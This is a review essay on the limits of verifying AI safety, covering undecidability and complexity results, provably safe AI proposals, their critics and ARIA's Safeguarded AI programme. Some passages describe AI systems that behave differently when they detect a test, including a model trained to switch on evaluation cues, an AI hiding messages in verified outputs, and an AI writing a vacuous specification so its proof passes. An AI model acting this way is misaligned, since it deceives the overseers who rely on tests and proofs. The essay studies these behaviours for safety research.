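The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no algorithm gets this right every time. Suppose an algorithm H did. We could then write a program G that reads a program's text and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", G loops forever, and otherwise G stops. When G runs on its own text, H is wrong whichever output it gives.

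Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extend this to harmful actions. In an office version, take any program T and build an agent that does two things:

1. It runs T in isolation, where T cannot touch any files.
2. If T stops, it deletes a file without approval.

This agent breaks the approval rule if and only if T stops. A verifier that could decide, for every agent, whether it ever breaks the rule would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such verifier exists. Rice's theorem of 1953 generalises the result to any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack. It doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "delete", which anyone can check.

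These theorems rule out a single procedure that works for all programs, but they don't rule out proofs about particular programs. For example, if T repeats one instruction forever, the agent above clearly never deletes anything. Likewise, the proof about PocketFlow's loop remains valid even though the general problem is undecidable.

Limiting verification to one agent doesn't always avoid the difficulty, though. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any other program. An office agent that runs whatever code arrives by email would meet this condition, and no algorithm could predict, for every email, whether the agent will try to delete a file. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) similarly argues from Turing's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems that sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable. But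 a containment proof like PocketFlow's does not require the agent to be predictable.

The claim that superintelligence cannot be contained also depends on a strict definition of a control strategy, which must block any program that would harm people and allow any that would not. A strategy that also blocks some harmless programs doesn't count. Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes of programs because they think a system that helps with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted this way. That may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness, not part of the theorem.

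### Safe programs that a rulebook misses

A gatekeeper who can read a program's code and take unlimited time is still subject to these limits. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, requires every verdict to come with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that another program can check in finite time. The paper asks whether a finite rulebook can provide certificates for all programs that comply with a norm, or for all that violate it:

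| Norm | Certificates for all violations? | Certificates for all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

To certify that an agent takes a forbidden action, it is enough to give the number of steps after which it does so. The "no" beside this certificate follows from the halting construction, which Pérez-Acle credits to Alfonseca and colleagues. As with the duty to report, an agent that hasn't answered a request could still do so later, and answering one request today doesn't show that it will answer the next.

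Most of this restates classical results, as Pérez-Acle acknowledges. A less familiar result is that for any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, there is a safe program about as long as the rulebook that it does not certify. A standard construction lets a program refer to its own text. Let q be the program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and deletes a file without approval if it finds one. A certificate would make q unsafe, and the rulebook never certifies unsafe programs, so no certificate exists. The search therefore never ends and q never deletes anything, so q is a safe program that the rulebook does not certify. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers, and each was less than 950 characters longer than its checker.

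People who believe the rulebook is sound can see that q is safe. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a similar program to argue that no AI system can be always correct, trusted and as capable as humans at the same time. Anyone who trusts the system can prove that the program always terminates, but the system has to abstain. The paper describes this as an interpretation of Gödel's and Turing's results. The human advantage comes entirely from the extra assumption of soundness. A second rulebook that takes the first one's soundness as an axiom could certify q too, but there would be another safe program that it could not certify.

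An office loses nothing by missing q, because nobody needs to run it. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can do its job if there is a checkable list containing every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system's kernel, works this way and rejects some safe extensions. A crude list, however, can exclude many safe models. Pérez-Acle classified every model of a simple type with three to five states, then tried a list of only those with no forbidden action anywhere. It included 71.9 per cent of the safe three-state models but only 47.3 per cent of the safe five-state ones.

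### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. It is low for one letter repeated a million times and almost certainly high for a million random letters. Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant behaviour above some level of complexity.

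The theorem is that, for large enough n, a sound formal theory cannot prove any statement of the form "record x complies with the policy, and K(x) > n". Suppose it could. A short program could then search the theory's proofs for such a statement and print the x in it. That program needs only the theory's rules and the number n, and even a million takes only 20 bits to write. So x has a description much shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

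The proof is correct, but it is Gregory Chaitin's 1974 theorem with the words "complies with the policy" added, and the argument does not use compliance. The theory fails to prove that x is complex, but it may still prove that x complies, which is all a verifier has to prove.

Hasan's corollary, that some complex compliant records cannot be certified, therefore does not follow. Suppose the policy forbids records that end with a deletion. A checker can certify any compliant record by reading its last entry, however long and random the rest is. This policy also meets Hasan's assumption that a large share of all possible records comply. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each record instead of relying on a fixed verifier, but the verifier in the theorem already works by checking such proofs, and if a record had no proof of compliance in the theory, there would be nothing to attach.

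### Building systems that always halt

One reply to the halting problem is to use only programs that are sure to stop, such as an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of calculations. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, restate Rice's theorem for AI but point out that it concerns arbitrary programs. Engineers can instead start with components that have a proven property and combine them in ways that preserve it.

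If the input is L bits long, a tester can in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and have a judge program assess each output. Melo and colleagues call this "decidable, though intractable". A 100-character email has 800 bits, so there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs. They therefore prefer a form of runtime enforcement, which runs the judge while the system is in use and replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts. They concede that defining the judge is the main difficulty.

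An agent calls its network repeatedly, so it may run forever even though each call stops. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of their paper, Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the agent to finish after a fixed number of steps. They also note that being able to decide whether a system is aligned does not make it aligned.

Melo and colleagues go too far in saying that guaranteed halting makes other properties decidable. Consider an agent that receives a number n, runs a program T for up to n steps, and deletes a file without approval if T has stopped by then. This agent always halts, but it breaks the rule against unapproved deletions for some n if and only if T eventually stops. Deciding whether it ever breaks the rule is therefore as hard as the halting problem. Exhaustive checking works only if the inputs are limited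 too, as they are in Melo and colleagues' network example.

### The cost of checking finite systems

Real computers have limited memory, and companies can limit how long an agent runs. With a limit of T steps, a checker can decide whether a program performs a forbidden action by running it in a sandbox for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster on every program. The proof again uses a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong.

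Without a time limit, a deterministic program that uses m bits of memory must repeat a state within 2ᵐ steps. That limit is about a trillion steps for 40 bits and more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ for one kilobyte. This growth is known as state explosion in model checking, and the theorem shows that no method avoids it in every case.

Hard cases may be rare unless someone creates them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for 128 steps found every violation among those whose correct classification was known. Random programs are a poor guide to the behaviour of a capable agent, which might write programs designed to defeat the checker. But a gatekeeper can refuse any program it fails to certify within its time limit, so the agent gains nothing by writing one that is hard to check.

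Yao (2025) proves in *The Alignment Trap* that checking perfect safety is coNP-complete. Given any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build a policy that acts safely when the formula is true and harmfully when it is false. The policy is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ combinations of values, so a fast safety check could also quickly decide whether a formula is always true, which is a famously hard problem in logic.

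Yao says the result extends to non-zero error tolerances, but only those below the smallest error the policy could have, which is about one input in a billion with 30 variables. For a tolerance of 0.1 per cent on randomly chosen inputs, the 3,000 clean runs calculated earlier are still enough, however many variables there are. Yao also claims that safe policies have measure zero, meaning a random draw would almost surely never find one. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's experiment, in which 0.372 per cent of 50,000 randomly drawn policies met its safety threshold.

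Verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, and harder still for some idealised transformers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects such results and notes that they describe the worst case, so a particular restricted system may still be easy to verify.

### Infallible, complete and tractable

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) combines several of these limits in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. The paper's main claim is that no algorithm can certify highly expressive AI systems infallibly (never approving an unsafe system), completely (approving every safe one) and tractably (fast) at once.

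For systems with unlimited inputs, the argument uses Rice's theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For finite systems, it uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical sentences that are true in every finite structure. The proof uses a sentence that describes a program's complete run. This sentence is true in some finite structure if and only if the program halts, so a procedure that listed everything true in all finite structures could also be used to list the programs that never halt, which is impossible.

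Gumbau Mezquita presents this as an answer to Melo and colleagues, conceding that someone can check one finite system exhaustively, but that no procedure can settle every question about all possible finite systems. An owner, though, has only one or a few systems to check. A guarantee for all sizes is also sometimes possible. For example, induction can prove the approval rule for any number of files. Trakhtenbrot's theorem means that any given method will fail to prove some true statements of this kind.

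The paper also overstates how long it takes to check a single finite system. It says that if the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ, some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure. That assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures, and some running times are longer than polynomial but still sub-exponential.

The main claim is correct for a verifier that must handle every program. But an engineer who gives up completeness can have a verifier that is fast and never approves an unsafe program. The validator for Cedar policies works this way, and it rejects some harmless policies as a result.

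In a second part of the paper, on AI systems that modify themselves, Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next version is safe if and only if this one is", and concludes that no algorithm can decide in general whether a modification has this property. That result is sound, but the paper's own example contradicts its corollary that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe even when the current one is known to be safe. In the example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one to input 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always outputs "unsafe" is correct whenever the current version is safe.

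A system can keep changing what it does and still have lasting certification, contrary to the corollary's further claim that it must first stop changing. For example, an agent whose nth version greets the owner with the number n and does nothing else never stops changing, yet a simple induction proves that no version ever deletes a file. A more useful example is an agent that can rewrite any part of itself except a verified approval check that controls all its deletions.

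Gumbau Mezquita also argues that any supervisor able to check a general AI must be a general AI too, and so needs its own supervisor. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so if the AI has to supply a proof with each modification, a small program that always halts can check it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this arrangement as a containment method, but objects that the AI would have to forgo safe modifications whose proofs are too complex.

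### Agents that differ only outside the tests

The arguments so far concern verifiers that can read a program. A tester who sees only behaviour faces a more basic problem, which Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states as a theorem with three premises:

1. The tester observes the agent in a finite set of situations.
2. Agents may respond to signs that they are being tested.
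3. There are two different agents that act identically in all the tested situations and differently elsewhere.

No test of this kind can tell the two agents apart. The probability of any test log depends only on the tester's inputs and the agent's choices in the tested situations. Both are the same for the two agents, so each possible log is as likely with one agent as with the other.

The third premise contains most of the conclusion, but it is easy to satisfy. It is enough to start with an agent that follows the approval rule and change its response to one untested email. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem conditional and compares it to the known limits of black-box software testing. The proof does not need the second premise, but an agent that recognises tests makes the problem worse, because more tests of the same type do not help.

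In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro compared two agents that had to cross a grid containing lava. One always took a safe route. The other took it only when it saw many guardrails, which were present in every test but only half the time in deployment. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the first failed in 0.024 per cent of episodes and the second in 48.4 per cent.

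Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to output one label when its prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model gave the correct label every time on the prompts used in training. When the prompts were reworded, it gave the correct label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases and neither label in two thirds of them. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a switch when trained to. It also suggests that varying the wording of a test can expose a crude switch, though a more capable model might recognise tests however they are worded.

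The theorem applies only to evidence from behaviour in tests. A runtime monitor also observes the agent in situations that nobody tested. An engineer can read an ordinary program's source code and find a line that makes it act differently during tests, and the theorem does not prevent developers from finding such a switch in a learned model's weights. But the switch may be spread over billions of weights that nobody knows how to interpret, and Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that a particular internal feature corresponds to robust alignment.

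## Proposals for provably safe AI and the objections to them

The undecidability theorems concern arbitrary programs, so engineers can still try to build AI systems whose safety can be proved. Two position papers, from 2023 and 2024, propose this for advanced AI, and a British government agency has committed £59 million to a programme based on the same idea. The original aims went well beyond approval checks and included guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world and the people in it.

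### Hardware that runs only proved code

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) observe in *Provably safe systems* that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check. For example, a complete checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, takes only 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI could therefore write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and people could use a small trusted checker to decide whether to accept it.

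George Necula proposed such "proof-carrying code" in 1998. Tegmark and Omohundro want to combine it with hardware that runs nothing else. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make its DNA, and spread it with drones. In their plan, the design software, the data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof of safety before operating. A device would erase its cryptographic keys if anyone tampered with it.

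The AI systems in use would mostly be ordinary code rather than neural networks. A network would learn a task, and other tools would then convert what it had learned into code that a verifier can handle. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they think neural networks have an advantage in learning but not in running what was learned. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

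The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every situation consistent with a set of assumptions can be proved from those assumptions. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful AI may well find.

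But the violation may be possible only under the engineer's assumptions, not in the real system. Suppose the assumptions leave out the fact that the nightly clean-up program skips the owner's folder. Her files are safe, but this can't be proved from the assumptions, because they also allow a clean-up program that deletes the files. A missing proof is a good reason to look for a flaw in the system, but it doesn't show that there is one.

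### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the idea a more general form. Their 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Joseph Halpern, who with Moses applied the logic of knowledge to processors exchanging messages. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three parts besides the AI:

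- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model

This is M ⊨ φ again, but M now includes the world as well as the software. The verifier lets an output reach the world only after it passes the check, so the AI itself can remain a black box. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

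The world model uses probabilities where the modeller knows them. For anything whose probabilities nobody knows, including much human behaviour, it lists a set of possibilities, and the verifier has to check the worst of them. Suppose the office's limit is one chance in 1,000 per year that a forged approval leads to a deletion. The model lets colleagues and strangers send any email, but assumes that each forgery has at most one chance in a million of passing a signature check. With up to 200 attempts a year, the risk is at most one in 5,000, and the system passes. With 10,000 attempts, the bound rises to one in 100, and the system fails. The guarantee therefore depends on an estimate of how many forgeries people will attempt each year.

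Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would give if it worked. These are some of their levels:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Among the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained black-box simulator | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| Specification | English text that a black-box AI interprets | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | Everything humans might want, in all contexts |
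| Verifier | Ad hoc tests | Random search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |

Only the top three of the 11 verifier levels count as strong guarantees. The lowest of them allows a search that stops early, provided that the amount left unchecked is known. A "guarantee" in this sense can therefore be a bound of 1 per cent rather than certainty.

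Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge engineers achieved this with calculations and safety margins, so the comparison is a better argument for quantitative modelling than for proof.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

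Andrew Dickson, who wrote one of the most detailed critiques of both papers, objects that proofs apply to symbol systems, and that nobody has proved that any physical machine will behave well. Engineers formally checked software on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they checked only for bugs and could not guarantee the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 per cent.

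Biology is harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus does to people is to simulate a human body for years. A body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replied that a guarantee needs a model to be sound, which is a less demanding standard than precision. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could check whether any of its proteins would let it in by interacting with a protein on the surface of human cells. This requires modelling a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius rather than a whole body. Because the method is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

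This answers the demand for a full simulation but covers only one kind of harm. A gene for a toxin can be dangerous without helping any virus enter a cell. Somebody has to think of each further route to harm and then build a separate model for it.

Omohundro instead replied that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. He wrote that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which DNA is safe. This target is much more plausible, and it resembles the office agent's approval rule. It is also a smaller claim than the one in the 2023 paper, where design software would produce only designs "provably safe for humans". With a list, the safety of the sequences depends on the board's judgement rather than on the proof.

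*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's objection that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current theories seem completely accurate for the conditions in which today's AI operates. They are probably right, but accurate physics helps little, because nobody can compute from particle physics whether a molecule is toxic or a colleague will believe an email. Engineers make such predictions using measurements and approximations, each of which can introduce errors.

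A world model can include a bound on its own errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Like other step-by-step guarantees, this one weakens as the plan gets longer. It also requires a value for ε, and there is no agreed way to find one for human behaviour.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a dangerous AI only has to predict the effects of the plan it chooses, and it can choose one whose effects are easy to predict. A verifier, however, needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might submit, or at least one whose errors lead the verifier to reject safe plans rather than accept unsafe ones.

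#### Shorter horizons and a way back

Verifying only a short stretch at a time places fewer demands on the model. In the black-box simplex architecture that Ammann describes, an unverified advanced controller shares the system with a simple backup controller. Before each step, a checker tests whether the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If not, the backup takes over at once.

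For example, a drone that flies towards a wall at up to 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs up to 10 metres to stop. If the checker runs once a second, the drone may travel another 10 metres before the next check, so the backup has to take over whenever the wall is less than 20 metres away. The proof depends only on the drone's speed limit, its braking rate, the time between checks and the position of the wall, so nobody has to predict what the advanced controller will do.

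For the office agent, a recent backup of every file would serve the same purpose, because the owner can reverse a deletion. A backup would not help if the agent sent an email that revealed a secret. The method works where the system can still reach a safe state, but much of the social harm that worries Dickson, such as misinformation, has no equivalent of braking.

An AI can also hide a message in a verified output, for instance to another AI or to a person it is trying to influence. If 1,000 solutions are acceptable, its choice among them can convey about ten bits. Ammann suggests requiring a second proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit. This could work for a scheduling problem with a single best schedule, but not for writing a letter, which has countless acceptable versions.

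#### Harm to other people's systems

Even when everything involved is software, it is harder to guarantee how a program affects other systems than to guarantee something about the program itself. One of Omohundro's critics gave the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug there. Ruling this out would require the code of every server the program might contact. An engineer who knows nothing about outsiders' computers can still prove that outsiders cannot break into the office agent, but she cannot prove that the agent will never damage those computers.

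Dickson raises another problem for buyers and regulators, who need to know that a given machine matches the one described in the proof. A synthesiser might differ because of a hidden circuit or a manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system, but accepts that these work only if the hardware is protected against tampering.

### Whether the difficulty only moves

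Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects mainly to the effort that proof would take. He maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. He thinks the three-part design only shifts the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

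Ammann and the 2024 paper reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that formal modelling at least puts them in writing, where regulators and the public can challenge them. This is an advantage over leaving assumptions buried in training data. It is less clearly an advantage over threat modelling, which also puts assumptions in writing, in words that more people can read. The formal version adds a check that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. This check is most useful when the reasoning is long and intricate, as in a communication protocol, and least useful when the reasoning is short and the doubt concerns the facts.

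Hatfield-Dodds also thinks a language model's weights are far too large and complex to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but says the guarantees in her approach are about outputs, relative to a world model, so the proof does not involve the weights.

Omohundro and Hatfield-Dodds disagree about replacing general AI agents with tools that only solve formally stated problems. Omohundro thinks such tools could solve any problem people want solved. Hatfield-Dodds answers that explicit software won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the next action and carrying out the answer. The second point has held up, since an LLM agent is more or less a language model inside such a loop. A gatekeeper around the loop would still limit it, but only if someone has installed one.

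His sharpest complaint is that advocates discuss feasibility in terms of closed, well-understood domains but importance in terms of powerful general AI. Ammann's account of the approach's scope partly supports him. She recommends it for power grids and supply chains, thinks it unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open, and says that it does not guarantee complete safety or solve alignment. She argues for its importance indirectly, on the grounds that securing infrastructure would limit the damage that a hostile person or AI could do.

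Hatfield-Dodds called the proposals "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Defenders replied that the 2024 paper was less than a year old, which was a reasonable answer at the time.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed it. ARIA's *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) describes a secure facility in which a contained frontier AI would produce narrower AI applications, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety in its context of use. ARIA planned to give one non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning for this. It also funded nine teams to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to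 develop safety-first AI* (2025).

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million award. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, which made a specialised effort seem much less valuable. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems.

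*Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, also drops the first thesis's political aim of building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verified gatekeepers. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes there that timely international consensus on this has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on open-source tools that AI agents can use to write models and proofs, and on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It runs until the end of 2027.

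By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, including work on containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices (aims listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). In a further call, ARIA asks teams to build software components with machine-checked security properties under stated assumptions. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and ARIA has a separate team attack each verified system. This is a sensible design because the attackers test the assumptions behind the proofs.

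The results from the earlier phase are mostly groundwork. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains, for example, interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses. It is now building products with industrial partners. ARIA has not yet presented an AI system that operates in a safety-critical setting under the kind of guarantee described in the first thesis, so Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration has not been met.

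The move to cybersecurity fits the objections fairly well. ARIA restricts its main claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks carried out by sending bits through wires, which excludes telephoning an employee to ask for her password. It argues that defenders have the advantage in pure cyber because the ways in are limited and, in principle, knowable. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which verified components, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

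### When proofs become cheap

Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon write proofs much faster and better than people. They were right that AI would get better at writing proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI posted several hundred mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, and about 45 per cent came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026).

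For software, the time saved could be large. Building the verified analyses for Cedar, the permission language, took 158 hours for the models and 505 for the proofs. If the proofs had taken no time, the work would have shrunk by 76 per cent. Faster proofs also make it practical to verify a program again after every change, and to extend a proof to the connecting code, where researchers found most of the bugs in verified systems. For physical machines, Ammann hopes that AI will find easily checked certificates, such as a function that assigns each state of a power grid a number that falls at each step until the grid is stable again.

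The 158 hours remain. Mathematicians have usually agreed on a statement long before anyone proves it, but nobody has agreed on the formula for "the agent deletes only what the owner wants deleted". Ammann writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to understand and audit. AI can help with that too, for instance by producing a case on which two drafts of a rule disagree, but the owner still has to decide which draft is right.

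Proofs that are easy to produce can even make a bad specification more dangerous. Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true once the specification is fixed. But if the AI that produces the proof also writes the specification, the easiest way to succeed is to write one that requires little, as happened with the vacuous specification in the PocketFlow experiment. So whoever sets the specification should be independent of whoever gets credit for the proof.

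Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon help to model biology or society, where decades of expert work have not produced the models that a guarantee would need. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle that question, because proving a theorem in number theory requires no measurements of the world.

### Narrow claims and broad ones

People use the phrase "provably safe" for claims of very different sizes:

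| Claim | Who makes it | What the proof would need |
|---|---|---|
| A software component has a stated security property | ARIA, in its cybersecurity work | The code and a list of possible attacks |
| A DNA synthesiser makes only approved sequences | Omohundro | A model of the machine and of tampering |
| A controller keeps a power grid within safe limits, with a stated probability | Ammann | A sound model of the grid, and a working monitor |
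| A household robot does tasks and no human comes to harm | Dalrymple and colleagues, as a more distant application | A definition of harm, and a model of homes and people |
| An AGI never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons | Tegmark and Omohundro, for AGI that runs only as proof-carrying code | Definitions of all three, and secure hardware everywhere |

Engineers have proved claims like the first many times, for access rules, kernels and cryptographic code. Whether the second and third can be proved depends on engineering details. Nobody has yet written the specification for the last two, so even a perfect prover could not prove them. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify, because it has disputed borderline cases and a measurable proxy for it may fail once a capable system starts to optimise against it.

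None of these authors claims to have proved that an AI has good values. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that a top-level contract "might encode basic human values", and Dalrymple and colleagues put a complete specification of human wishes at the top of their scale but give no method for writing one. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted asked for something more limited, namely provable mechanisms against specific dangerous actions, such as an AI copying data out without permission. Even proving that an AI cannot do this requires a list of every route by which data can leave, including easily overlooked ones such as the software-installation service that OpenAI's agents used for messages.
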